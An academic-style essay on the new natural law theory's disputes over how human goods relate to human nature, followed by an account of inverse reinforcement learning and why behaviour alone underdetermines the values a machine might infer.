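Like Lisska, Finnis thinks that the goods depend on what human beings happen to be. He agreed in his 1980 book that people would have different duties if they had a different nature, and he said that the basic goods are good for human beings with the nature they have. Yet he denied that anyone infers the goods from that nature. Critics have found it hard to see how he can hold both views, but the first is about what makes something good for human beings, and the second is about how people find out that it is good.

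People can know a fact before they know what explains it. Sugar dissolves in coffee because of its molecular structure, but people learned that it dissolves by stirring it in, long before anyone knew about molecules. Finnis thinks that human nature similarly explains why friendship is good for us, although people learn that it is good by having friends and wanting them.

### What makes something good

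The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on natural law ethics describes three accounts of what makes something good. Hobbes thought that the good is whatever people desire, and that people are similar enough to share one central desire, to avoid violent death. Aquinas and most of his successors think that a thing's good is whatever completes it, given its nature. A few writers follow Plato and hold that knowledge and beauty are simply good, and that human nature determines only which goods we can attain.

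Platonists and followers of Aquinas can both accept Finnis's statement that the goods would differ if human nature did, so it doesn't yet give the traditional Thomists what they want. Suppose human beings had evolved with no sense of pitch, so that music was not a human good. A follower of Aquinas would say that music completed nothing in us, while a Platonist would say that music was as good as ever and that we were missing it. When Grisez says that human nature makes our fulfilment possible, he could be giving either answer.

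Finnis is clearer in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Aquinas' Moral, Political, and Legal Philosophy*. He says that the object of an inclination is desirable because it would contribute to anyone's flourishing, and that the goods make people more complete. This is Aquinas's account of what makes something good. Finnis therefore accepts the traditional Thomists' claim on that question, and his dispute with them is about how we know what is good.

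### How people learn what human nature is

Finnis bases his view of knowledge on a rule that Aquinas uses throughout his work. We can understand the nature of something that acts only by first understanding its capacities, its capacities by first understanding its acts, and its acts by first understanding their objects, which are what the acts aim at. A zoologist who hears a bat clicking in the dark won't understand the clicks, or the bat's ability to make them, until she sees that the bat is using them to find moths. The objects of human action include being healthy, knowing things and having friends. Finnis concludes that we must grasp these goods before we can have an adequate account of human nature.

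Finnis uses the rule against an argument of Aristotle's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Aquinas, McInerny's interpretation rests on this argument. Aristotle argued that because each craft has its own function, human life must have one too, and that this function must be peculiar to human beings. Finnis replies that, as Aquinas explains it, the argument assumes that nature does nothing in vain. That assumption depends on a divine mind having made nature, which Aquinas thought provable but not self-evident. Finnis also doesn't see why an activity should be more worth doing because only human beings do it. Aquinas didn't think reason was peculiar to human beings, since he believed that angels have it too.

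These are good objections to the argument from function, but the rule about objects doesn't establish everything Finnis wants. The rule requires us to learn about objects first, but not to see them as worth pursuing. The zoologist, for example, understood what moths are to a bat without finding moths desirable. Finnis needs the further claim that nobody can understand the objects of human choice without seeing the point of them. This is plausible for reading, as the case of the observer watching people look at marks on paper suggests. It is less plausible for health, since a vet can know what health is in a lizard.

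Finnis also concedes that people need some understanding of human nature before they can grasp the goods, because they have to notice what causes what and what they are able to do. He now divides the curious child's insight in two. She first understands that answers are instances of knowledge, something general that people can have, and then, often at nearly the same moment, that having it is good. The first insight includes no direction to act, and it looks like theoretical knowledge about a human capacity.

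Long (2020), in *Natural Law and Natural Rights and the Negation of the Objective Priority*, argues that all knowledge that comes before desire and intention is theoretical in its manner, whatever it is about. He cites Aquinas's statement that the practical intellect knows truth just as the theoretical intellect does and adds only a direction to action. Grisez had told Flippen that the will can't desire an end until the intellect has proposed it. Long accepts that order but concludes, against Grisez, that what the intellect first proposes isn't yet practical.

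But Long also grants that, in a clear sense, the principles are not inferred. By "derived" he means that they flow from earlier natural knowledge, not that they are the conclusion of a proof. Finnis could accept much of this, since the child in his example must know what knowledge is before she sees that it is good. They still disagree about whether seeing that knowledge is good, before wanting it, is theoretical. Long counts a thought as practical if the thinker already intends to act, while Finnis counts it as practical if it gives a direction. In Question 94, Aquinas says that practical reason naturally apprehends the human goods, which is as awkward for Long as it was for Flippen.

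I think the more serious difficulty for Finnis is his concession that the goods are grounded in human nature. A chemist who understands why sugar dissolves can predict that some other substance will dissolve too. Likewise, if human nature explains why knowledge is good, someone who understood human nature well enough should be able to infer that knowledge is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on natural law says it is hard to see how a natural law theorist could consistently rule out this inference.

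Finnis can reply that an adequate account of human nature already includes what people have learned by acting, so nobody could first learn of the goods from it. That seems right, but people could still use the account to settle a disputed case, such as whether play is a basic good. So the distinction between what the goods depend on and how people know them explains why people don't have to infer the goods from human nature, but it doesn't show that they never can.

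### Hittinger's critique

Hittinger's 1987 book is mainly about the ground of the goods. Its central argument has four steps:

1. A theory of natural law must show how nature is normative for practical reason, meaning how what human beings are by nature sets a standard for what they decide to do.
2. Showing this requires a philosophy of nature, including an account of human beings and of the reality to which they belong.
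3. Grisez and Finnis start from practical principles that they don't base on such a philosophy, and they never supply one.
4. Their treatment of religion exposes the gap, because what counts as a good relation to God depends on what is true about God.

Hittinger, quoted by Long, gives the example of Aztec human sacrifice. The Aztecs found their rites attractive and gratifying, so Hittinger thinks Grisez must say they shared in the good of religion. Grisez can condemn the killing as an attack on life, but on Hittinger's reading the rite is still a genuine instance of religion. Nature would then seem to speak "with a forked tongue", directing the priest toward the sacrifice while moral norms forbade it.

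Hittinger also argues that the supposedly self-evident good of religion depends on an act of faith. In his theological work, Grisez describes religion as harmony with God, which people find when their choices agree with God's will, but he also says that the duty to obey God is not self-evident. If Hittinger is right, Grisez has to say either that believers and unbelievers have different goods, or that they have one good that unbelievers can't pursue rightly.

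Grisez answers by comparing religion to health. All of medicine presupposes that health is a good to be protected, but nobody expects this principle to answer medical questions. Likewise, people who inquire into religion presuppose that harmony with a more-than-human source of meaning and value is good, but they need metaphysics and other studies to judge whether a particular religion provides it. He also denies that there are two goods, holding that people conceive the same good differently depending on what they believe. A person without faith, in his view, can do some right religious acts but cannot act entirely rightly toward God. He thinks people can derive the duty to obey a recognisable divine command from moral principles without first having faith.

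The comparison with health gives Grisez a good answer about the Aztecs. A man who drinks mercury to prolong his life acts for the sake of health but destroys it. Likewise, a priest may act for the sake of harmony with the gods without achieving any. The priest's satisfaction doesn't show that he has achieved it, because Grisez doesn't define a good as whatever attracts people. But this answer depends on theoretical truths about the gods, and it leaves the self-evident principle with rather little content. The principle seems to amount to the claim that if everything depends on something more than human, it is good to be on good terms with it.

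Part of Hittinger's objection still holds because of that "if". Nobody needs an argument that health exists, but people disagree about whether God does, and if neither God nor anything similar exists, there is nothing of that kind to be in harmony with. Finnis seems to have noticed the problem. Grisez reports that Finnis first listed religion with a question mark because he had put off the questions about God. Hittinger took the question mark to apply to the whole project. Grisez is right that it applied only to religion, but it was appropriate there.

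Grisez replies that Hittinger assumes the first step of the argument and never tries to establish it. He adds that he and his colleagues were trying to answer questions in ethics and theology, not to recover an older doctrine. The reply is fair if "normative" means that norms follow logically from a description of nature that contains no norms. But Grisez accepts that nature is normative in a weaker sense, because it determines what will fulfil people. In an encyclopedia article that he complains Hittinger ignored, he had written that each person determines what they actually seek as their last end, but that what they should seek is "predetermined by the nature of man" and by man's place in reality.

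Robert George also replied to Hittinger, in a 1988 review, and returned to the subject in a 1992 essay on natural law and human nature. He argued that critics of the new theory wrongly assume that if people don't derive their knowledge of the goods from knowledge of human nature, the goods themselves have no basis in human nature. The example of sugar shows why he is right.

His reply answers the charge that the theory cuts the goods off from nature, but it doesn't explain how human nature grounds them. Grisez and Finnis leave much of that explanation to metaphysics and the philosophical study of human beings. Its absence does no harm to someone who already sees that knowledge is good, but it matters more to a reader who can't tell whether procreation is a basic good of its own, since the explanation might have helped her decide.

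### Are the first principles already moral?

In his 1980 lecture, McInerny raises two objections that would matter even if everyone agreed about where the goods come from. The first is to Finnis's statement that his chapters on the basic goods make no moral judgments. McInerny finds it strange to call the first principles of natural law "pre-moral" when they are supposed to be the principles of morality.

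Suppose a bookkeeper steals from her employer to pay for her son's operation. She is acting for the good of life, and so is the surgeon. The new theorists' first principles have to cover wrongdoers too, so they can't be the basis for condemning the theft. Finnis now calls them "only incipiently moral". Moral judgment requires a further principle about how to pursue the goods. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Aquinas, Finnis finds this principle in the command to love one's neighbour as oneself. He reads the command almost as a summary of the first principles, since they direct us to goods that other people can share in as much as we can. In Grisez's version, people should choose only what is compatible with willing the fulfilment of all human beings and communities.

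Grisez's principle condemns the theft if the bookkeeper is treating her employer's good as though it didn't count. But the principle itself needs support. Grisez says it is too basic to be deduced, and he defends it indirectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on natural law objects that his defense assumes that a proper response to the goods must aim at a complete human community. A person could know all seven goods and still ask why she should care whether strangers share in them.

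McInerny points out that Aquinas, in question 100, groups the first principles with the moral precepts. He also reads those principles as already requiring people to pursue each good rationally. On this reading, the bookkeeper falls short of the precept about life itself, not just of some later principle.

He admits that the word "moral" matters little here. If a precept in the strict sense tells people what they must do to reach an end, then directives that only point to the end are moral precepts in a weaker sense. McInerny suspects that Grisez and Finnis may mean no more than this. If so, they disagree with him mostly about whether to build "rationally" into the first principles or add it afterwards. Hittinger thought Grisez's account was contradictory because it would make moral goodness both moral and pre-moral. Grisez answered that he distinguishes the human good as a whole from its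 parts, one of which is moral good.

### Are some goods higher than others?

McInerny's second objection is to Finnis's claim that there is no objective hierarchy among the basic goods. Finnis argues that the goods are equally self-evident, that none is merely a part of another or a means to it, and that each can reasonably seem the most important when we concentrate on it. On his view, a surgeon may organise her life around health and a scholar around knowledge without either ranking the goods wrongly.

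McInerny thinks the point of denying that the basic goods can be ranked is to stop people from attacking one good for the sake of a higher one, and he doubts that the denial is necessary. A ranking would permit such attacks only if it made the lower goods only means to the higher ones. Aristotle and Aquinas ranked contemplation highest, but they didn't think that health or friendship was good only as a means to it, or that anyone could spend a whole life contemplating. McInerny also thinks an objective ranking lets a surgeon and a scholar set different priorities for their own lives.

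He is right that a good can be subordinate to another without being merely a means to it. But Finnis's 1980 argument against destroying one instance of a good to bring about another relies on the claim that neither is worth more than the other. If knowledge ranks above life, a doctor who could learn something important from a fatal experiment needs some other reason not to perform it. Traditional Thomists have such reasons, including justice, but they can't use Finnis's argument unchanged.

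Grisez's position is less extreme than the phrase "no hierarchy" suggests. He ranks intelligible goods above mere satisfactions of the senses, and basic goods above instrumental ones. He also allows that religion has an objective priority from the standpoint of Christian faith. But he denies that anyone can measure the goods in particular options against each other. His example is a couple deciding the night before Thanksgiving whether to have a slow family breakfast or get the children up for a special service. Ranking religion first among the goods doesn't settle which morning would be better.

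This seems right about the couple, and McInerny could agree, because a ranking of kinds of good does little to determine what someone should choose in a particular case. For example, a scholar with appendicitis should go to hospital even if she ranks contemplation highest.

These disputes affect how much a person knows from the list of goods alone. On the new theory, a student who has memorised the seven goods listed in 1987, and learned nothing else about ethics, knows what kinds of things give people reasons to act, but not yet that the bookkeeper did wrong. On McInerny's view, she has the parts of the human good without their order or the instruction to pursue them rationally, so she may have misunderstood what the list contains. On either view, she doesn't know why these seven goods are on it. If a classmate proposes adding pleasure, she can ask whether pleasure seems to give a reason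 for acting, but the list won't help her answer.

### Murphy's single fact

In *Natural Law and Practical Rationality* (2001), the philosopher Mark Murphy tried to reconcile derivationism, the view that people infer the goods from human nature, with inclinationism, the view that people grasp them directly. Derivationists have trouble explaining how people with no philosophy know the goods. Inclinationists avoid that problem but, unlike derivationists, have trouble explaining what direct insight has to do with human nature, which is supposed to be the ground of the goods.

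Murphy's solution, the Real Identity Thesis, is that a single state of affairs makes two statements true. Practical reason grasps it as "knowledge is a good to be pursued", and theoretical reason grasps it as "knowledge is an aspect of human flourishing". Suppose a woman knows a good deal about her upstairs neighbour and about a novelist who uses a pen name, but doesn't realise that they are the same person. She can't infer that her neighbour writes novels from what she knows about the neighbour, yet one person makes both sets of beliefs true.

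If Murphy is right, the practical statement is grounded in human nature, but nobody has to derive it. Anyone who accepts the identity can use each kind of knowledge to check the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on natural law suggests that practical insight could help connect facts about human nature to goods, and that the study of human nature could correct an account that relied on inclinations alone and so had to count power and prestige as goods.

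But somebody has to discover the identity first. The woman might do so by recognising her neighbour's photograph on a book jacket, but it isn't clear what the equivalent would be here. Arancibia Collao (2018), in *Natural Law Moral Epistemology*, observes that Murphy keeps the central inclinationist claim, that the principles are self-evident, and that his middle way is more a thesis about what there is than about how we know it. That seems correct, because Murphy explains how Finnis's two statements can both be true but not how a person who lacks the insight could acquire it. *A Critical Review of Natural Law and Practical Rationality* (2003) is more favourable, judging that Murphy does find a way between the older metaphysical approach and the newer practical one.

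A review of Murphy's *Natural Law and Practical Rationality* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* raises two objections, one of which is that some goods seem to have nothing to do with human flourishing. It is good that the Amazon rainforest should thrive, whether or not this benefits us, and Christians worship God because God deserves it, not because it makes their lives go well. Murphy could limit his thesis to human goods and say that caring for the forest is one of them. But people who protect the forest usually do so for its own sake, so at least some reasons for acting would then fall outside his theory.

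The other objection concerns the theoretical half of the identity. If human flourishing is whatever evolutionary biology says it is, my flourishing can require taking your food. One can reply that human flourishing also includes art, religion and friendship, but an account that covers these has to distinguish good friendships from bad ones, which zoology can't do. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews concludes that the contrast between a theoretical and a practical route isn't sharp. One fact could still make both statements true, but the theoretical route may already use practical knowledge, and then its agreement with the practical route is weaker evidence that either is right.

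### Moschella and her critics

In her 2025 book, Moschella tries to correct misconceptions that she thinks are behind most of the traditional Thomists' criticisms. She keeps Finnis's view of how people know the goods. In *Human Flourishing, Morality, and God*, a Church Life Journal essay drawn from the book, she also separates what morality depends on from how people know it. She thinks people can know moral norms, and recognise that the norms bind them, without knowing that God exists, even though God is the ultimate source of the moral order. Similarly, a physicist can establish Newton's laws without mentioning God, although this leaves open why there is any physical order.

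Belief in God still makes a practical difference on her account. She imagines a political leader who could end a just war quickly by bombing civilians. The leader may know that this is wrong but, faced with an estimate of the lives it would save, find it hard to believe that refusing serves the human good. Believing that the norm against bombing civilians comes from a God who wants people to flourish could help the leader hold to it. This gives God a place in the theory without making God a premise of it. That answers part of Hittinger's complaint, but it doesn't give an atheist a way to tell whether religion is a good.

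The argument has since continued. Moschella defends the new theory and Pakaluk the classical one in *Natural Law: 5 Views*, a collection reviewed in the Acton Institute's *Reasoning About What We Already Know*. The Journal of Christian Legal Thought's *Natural Law in Education & Practice* (2026) includes a conversation with Moschella about the book. The Journal of Natural Law's Spring 2026 issue printed a four-part debate between Moschella and Robert Koons, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin. She argued for the new theory, he argued against it, and each then responded to the other.

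Harms, a traditional Thomist, explains why the book did not persuade her in a review with the same title, *Ethics, Politics, and Natural Law*. She praises the book's clarity and welcomes its "vocation principle", under which people should order the goods in their own lives by giving priority to commitments they have already made. People can then set priorities without an objective ranking, though a student with few commitments would still have to decide which to take on.

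Harms's main objection is that "good" has no meaning without reference to the nature of the thing whose good it is. Moschella can accept this as a claim about what goodness consists in. But it seems too strong as a claim about what people must have in mind when they call something good, because a child can see that finding things out is good before she has any general idea of human nature.

Harms's objection about virtue is harder to answer. Aquinas treats a virtue as something that perfects human action in accordance with the good of human nature, whereas Moschella describes virtues as embodying moral principles. Harms thinks Moschella's account leaves no clear way to say what virtues are for, or which traits are virtues. Moschella could say that courage is a virtue because it keeps people acting for real goods when they are afraid. That gives courage a purpose, but it relies on a fact about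 human nature, since beings who never felt fear wouldn't need courage. Moschella can accept this without giving up her position. The fact helps explain what people need to pursue the goods well, and she denies only that people learn what the goods are from such facts.

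## Inferring values from what people do

Moschella and Harms disagree about how people learn what is good, but both assume a learner who has been curious, made friends and felt afraid. A machine that learns values from behaviour has only a record of what people did and in what circumstances. The main technique for estimating what people value from such a record is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a score and the machine learns by trial and error how to raise it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with somebody's actions and infers the scores that would explain them.

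Programmers want to infer scores from what people do because scoring rules are often hard to write down. In chess, a win can count as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Nobody has a comparable formula for cleaning a table well, but many people can show a robot how they do it.

### States, actions, policies and rewards

A state is the situation a person is in, such as standing at a canteen counter with cake and salad on it. An action is something she can do there. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, so a complete policy describes what she would do in every state but not why. A reward is a number for how much an action in a given state is worth to her, whether or not she enjoys it. The method also needs a model of how her actions lead to new states and a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward is multiplied for each step it lies in the future.

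Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that economists have long worked on the same problem under another name. Denmark, for example, has taxed new cars heavily for so long that its records contain little about how people behave when the tax is low. Economists estimated what car owners wanted from their behaviour under the high tax, then computed what the same people would do under other taxes. A method that only copied past behaviour couldn't have done this. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved overall route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

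To work back from actions to rewards, a method needs a rule connecting the two. People don't always do what is best by their own lights, so the usual rule lets them make mistakes, but fewer when more is at stake:

odds of choosing A over B = exp(b × (reward of A − reward of B))

Here b measures how reliably the person follows her values. If b is zero, she chooses at random whatever the rewards are, and if b is very large, she almost always takes the better option. Specialists call this rule Boltzmann rationality. When an action has later consequences, its reward in the formula must include the discounted rewards it leads to, but this isn't necessary for a choice of lunch.

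### Cake or salad

Suppose a woman picks cake over salad at 70 per cent of her lunches. The odds are 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.33, and the natural logarithm of 2.33 is about 0.85, so b times the difference in reward is about 0.85. Her choices determine only that product, and at least three quite different women could have made the same choices.

| Account of the woman | b | Value of cake minus value of salad | Temptation toward cake | b × (value + temptation) |
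|---|---|---|---|---|
| She values cake more | 1 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |
| She values cake less and tends to act against her values | −1 | −0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |
| She values cake less but feels tempted | 1 | −1 | 1.85 | 0.85 |

In the last row, temptation affects what she does but isn't part of what she values. A machine designed to serve her would bring cake on the first account and salad on the other two. Watching her for another ten years wouldn't show which account is right, because all three already predict that she takes cake 70 per cent of the time, and more observations would only confirm that figure more precisely. This is underdetermination, where the same data fit several incompatible accounts equally well.

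The second woman is implausible, and the standard formula excludes her by requiring b to be positive. That requirement is a sensible assumption, but it was not learned from the lunches. The third woman is ordinary. *Full-Stack Alignment*, a 2025 paper on values in AI and institutions, objects that preferences inferred from behaviour mix people's values with impulse purchases, addiction and social pressure, and provide no way to separate them. That objection is right at least about the cake record.

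Economists have another way to explain the 30 per cent of lunches at which she takes salad. They often assume that a person always picks the best option, based on things the observer can't see, such as how hungry she is. Rawat and Rust show that, under a particular assumption about these unseen influences, this leads to the same formula. So the "noise" in her choices could be error or good judgment about facts missing from the record.

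### Two early results

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem for machine learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and described the whole set of reward functions that would make it so. The set is always large. If every action has a reward of zero, any behaviour is optimal, because no other behaviour could earn more. Doubling all the rewards doesn't change the best actions either, so that ambiguity is harmless. Later work showed that an observer can remove other ambiguities by watching an optimal agent in enough different environments.

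Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped the assumption that the observer knows how well the person acts. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both from it. Even if the observer knows the person's policy perfectly, including what she would do in situations that never arise, any reward function fits that policy, given a suitable planner. This is because there is always a planner that produces the policy whatever the rewards are.

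The obvious reply is that such a planner is a cheat. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points on a graph, and scientists cope by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They found three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The person values nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour regardless.
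- She values whatever she does at each moment, and she is perfectly rational in pursuing it.
- She disvalues whatever she does at each moment, and she is perfectly irrational.

Each explanation needs only a description of her behaviour and a few extra lines of code. No correct explanation can be much shorter, because any program that contains her planner and rewards can also generate her behaviour.

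Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true explanation is longer. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct account of people's values and errors would have to contain many facts like this one. Armstrong and Mindermann call this claim a conjecture, and someone could still hope for a compact theory from which all the biases follow.

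Such a theory wouldn't solve the whole problem, though. Reversing both the true rewards and the true planner, as with the woman whose b is −1, gives a pair that predicts exactly the same behaviour and takes only a couple of extra minus signs to write. This holds for any reasonable programming language, though one could invent a strange language in which the true pair is very short. So a preference for simple explanations can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposites, which seems more damaging than the conjecture about length.

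In their example of opposite values, a poker player called Alice holds a full house. Her opponent Bob can beat her only if he holds one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out that Bob probably doesn't hold those cards. Or perhaps she wants to charm Bob by letting him win, and his confidence has convinced her that he does hold them. The call is consistent with both goals, even though they are opposites in this hand.

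Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is". But what Alice wants is a fact about Alice, so the failure to infer it from her behaviour is a failure to get from one kind of fact to another. Grisez and Finnis were concerned with a further step, since somebody who knew exactly what Alice wanted would still not know whether it was worth wanting. *The Specification Trap*, a 2025 paper on alignment, is closer to their concern. It argues that more data on behaviour can't close the gap between what people chose and what they ought to choose. To learn what is good from behaviour, a machine would have to work out both what people want and whether it is worth wanting.

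People work out one another's aims every day and often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that humans must share assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these "normative assumptions" and hold that nobody could derive them from observation alone.

### How wrong the formula can be

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer assumes nothing about the planner, but working methods always need some assumption about it. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate asked how far people can depart from such an assumption before the inferred rewards go wrong. They give their fullest answer in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

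Getting the size of b wrong does little harm. If a machine assumes that the woman's b is 2 when it is 1, it will estimate the difference between cake and salad at 0.42 instead of 0.85, but it will still put them in the right order. Skalse and Abate proved that even when the formula is quite wrong about how often people make each mistake, it still identifies the best actions if, in every state, people take the best action more often than any other. This guarantee fails if they don't. The woman who feels tempted takes the worse option at 70 per cent of her lunches, so a machine using the standard formula would get her values backwards and become more confident in its mistake as the record grew. A method that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no departure from it.

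Even a correct formula leaves some ambiguity, which is harmless in the environment where the machine learned the rewards but can matter elsewhere. Suppose the canteen also sells a surprise dessert, which is cake half the time and fruit the other half. If the machine only has data on how often the woman buys the surprise, it can estimate its average value to her but not whether she prefers cake or fruit. If the canteen then starts putting cake in nine boxes out of ten, the machine can't predict whether she will like the surprise more or less than before.

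Discounting creates a similar problem. A man training for a marathon may care only about finishing it, or he may care about each week's progress as he makes it. With suitable numbers, both accounts predict the same training if he discounts the future at a particular rate. If the machine then plans for him using a slightly different rate, the two accounts can lead it to different plans. The new natural law theorists ask people for their reasons for acting, partly to separate means from ends, which his training schedule alone may not do.

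Wrong assumptions about how people discount the future, or about which actions lead to which outcomes, can also spoil the inference. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measure the error in an inferred reward function on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means that the inferred and true rewards are almost unrelated. They proved that if the assumed discount factor differs at all from the person's real one, the error is not guaranteed to stay below 0.5. This is worrying because researchers often choose a discount factor fairly arbitrarily, and psychologists have found that people don't discount at a constant rate. Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors.

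These are worst-case results, so they rule out a guarantee that inference will succeed but don't show that it usually fails. The proof of one result, about small disturbances in the observed behaviour, uses the case of people who hardly care about anything, and Skalse and Abate admit that such people are probably rare.

Experiments suggest that the danger extends beyond strange cases. *Human irrationality* (2021), by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan, describes simulating people with various kinds of irrationality and trying to recover their rewards. When the machine knew which kind of irrationality it was dealing with, the irrationality sometimes hindered the inference and sometimes helped it. Wrongly assuming noisy choice did much more harm than any of the irrationalities. One simulated person could see only a few steps ahead and chose a small nearby reward because a larger one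 was out of sight. The noisy-choice formula implied that the larger reward couldn't have been worth much more to him.

Adjusting b only partly solves this. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) compared a fixed b of 1, a b fitted to each simulated person, and a perfect model of that person's bias. Fitting b helped, but no value of b could always reproduce a systematic bias, since b describes how often people go wrong and not in which direction. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) proposes testing the formula on people whose goal is known. If it can't explain what they do, it won't recover their goal when that goal is unknown.

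A machine can also be wrong about what the options were. If the salad runs out early and the only alternative to cake is a dish the woman is allergic to, she will take the cake. If the machine's model still includes the salad, it will count her choice as evidence that she prefers cake. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) found that in the most extreme case, a person's best available choice looks to the robot like the worst one possible, and the robot's estimate moves strongly toward the opposite of the true rewards.

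### Assumptions that restore an answer

Since behaviour alone doesn't determine the rewards, researchers have to add something. The simplest addition is a convention, which selects one answer but doesn't show that it is true. If we set b to 1 and the value of salad to 0, the value of cake must be 0.85. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses a more sophisticated convention of this kind to pick one reward function from the many that fit. But it acknowledges that if people don't choose in the way the model assumes, the result needn't be the reward they really have.

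Other methods assume outright that people act well enough for their values to be inferred. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with agents whose behaviour is guided primarily by their values. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) assumes that some of the players are at least approximately optimal. Even then, a single fixed pair of strategies may not be enough to recover a player's exact rewards, so the paper aims for rewards that would lead to roughly the same strategic behaviour. That is a reasonable aim for predicting what a competitor will do, but less useful for finding out what the competitor cares about.

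In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) replace the assumption about behaviour with many examples in which the person's rewards are already known. From these, a machine learns to predict rewards directly from behaviour. The behaviour can be as irrational as one likes, as long as people are irrational in the same way in new cases. In one simulated task, a robot had to pick up an object and put it somewhere, but the demonstrations were only gestures toward the goal, with nothing picked up. On a scale where 1 means reaching the goal exactly, robots trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.822, compared with 0.903 for robots trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitated the gestures scored zero or less. The method also came close to the maximum on an older benchmark with six kinds of flawed decision-maker.

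These impressive results show that bad behaviour can carry good information about a goal. But the method needed up to 1,280 example tasks, each with thousands of situations for which the simulator supplied the correct reward. No simulator can do that for a human life. Someone would have to label the examples by judging what the woman at the counter really valued, which is the judgment the machine was supposed to make. Schwarzer and colleagues acknowledge that extending the method to rewards researchers must estimate themselves is an open problem.

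Another possibility is to intervene and see how the person reacts. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) studied simulated users who choose repeatedly among options with unknown chances of paying off, like slot machines. The observer sees the choices but not the payoffs. Suppose one user fails to notice a quarter of her wins on two machines that pay out 80 and 40 per cent of the time. She sees as many wins as an attentive user whose machines pay out 60 and 30 per cent of the time. If the two start with the same beliefs and choose in the same way, they will behave identically. Biechy and colleagues proved that no observer can distinguish such users by their choices. Statistical classifiers trained on thousands of choice histories were right 50.0 per cent of the time, the same as guessing.

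Confirmation bias, in which a user discounts the failures of an option she already trusts, is easier to detect. The observer makes the trusted option fail repeatedly and checks whether the user gives up on it, as an unbiased user would, or keeps returning to it. In the simulations, this test separated the two kinds of user almost completely within 16 rounds if the observer could also force the user to keep choosing that option, and within 27 if it had to wait for her to choose it. But forced failures cannot identify the user who overlooks some of her wins, because she sees every loss correctly. An observer therefore has to know what sort of bias to look for before choosing a test.

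Biechy and colleagues don't recommend the procedure for real users. They say that users would stop trusting a system after 16 failures in a row, and that fabricating outcomes should be prohibited. It is also unclear whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching.

A gentler way to intervene is to tell people what the machine has inferred and let them correct it. Suppose a man shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee and passes the cup over his laptop. He may not care about the laptop, or he may not have been thinking about it. According to *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), demonstrations alone can't distinguish these cases. The robot therefore explains in words which preferences it has inferred, and the man gives further demonstrations if the explanation is wrong. This seems much more promising than deliberately causing failures, though it brings in evidence from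 language, which has problems of its own. It also assumes that the man will demonstrate what he really cares about once the robot draws his attention to it.

Developers of language models have a related problem when they train a model on people's choices between its answers. One remedy is to use a lower b for situations in which people tend to be biased, so that their choices count for less. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) objects that this also discards the judgments of people who avoided the bias, and proposes setting b according to the response. If raters tend to prefer longer answers, for example, a rater who chose the shorter one deserves more trust than one who chose the longer. The idea is sound, but it works only for someone who already knows that length doesn't make an answer good.

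### Which choices to trust

Armstrong and Mindermann agree that we could probably find out what Alice wants by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards. If she calls when she is sure to lose, she presumably wants Bob to win. But this relies on her choosing well when she is well informed.

The same method works on the cake. Suppose the canteen lets people order a day ahead, and the woman orders salad nine times out of ten when she does. With b equal to 1, these orders imply that cake is worth about 2.20 less to her than salad, since ln(0.1/0.9) is about −2.20. Her choices at the counter still imply that cake is worth 0.85 more. If she chooses well when she orders ahead, she values salad more, and the counter adds a temptation of about 3.04. But she may instead choose well at the counter, in which case she values cake more and ordering ahead pushes her toward salad by the same amount, perhaps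 because a colleague collects the orders and she wants to seem disciplined. The machine can work out from the new data how much the two situations differ, but not which of them distorts her choice.

Most people would trust the order made in advance, and they could cite some evidence. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) distinguishes people who know they are prone to temptation from people who are merely uncertain about the future. The first group will give something up to commit themselves, for example by leaving their credit cards at home when they go to a casino, while the second group prefers to keep its options open. So if the woman would pay the canteen to hold her to her order, that is a good sign of temptation, but not proof. A person with an eating disorder may also try hard to bind herself to salad, and few of us would say her plans express her values better than her hunger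 does.

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) builds a similar choice into its model of people who use recommendation systems. One part of the user decides whether to start listening to music, and a more impulsive part determines how long she keeps listening. A platform that judges preferences by listening time learns about the impulsive part. The model assigns the user's real interest, such as having calm music while she works, to the part that decides whether to start. This assumption is plausible for someone with work to do, but the platform could not discover it from her listening history.

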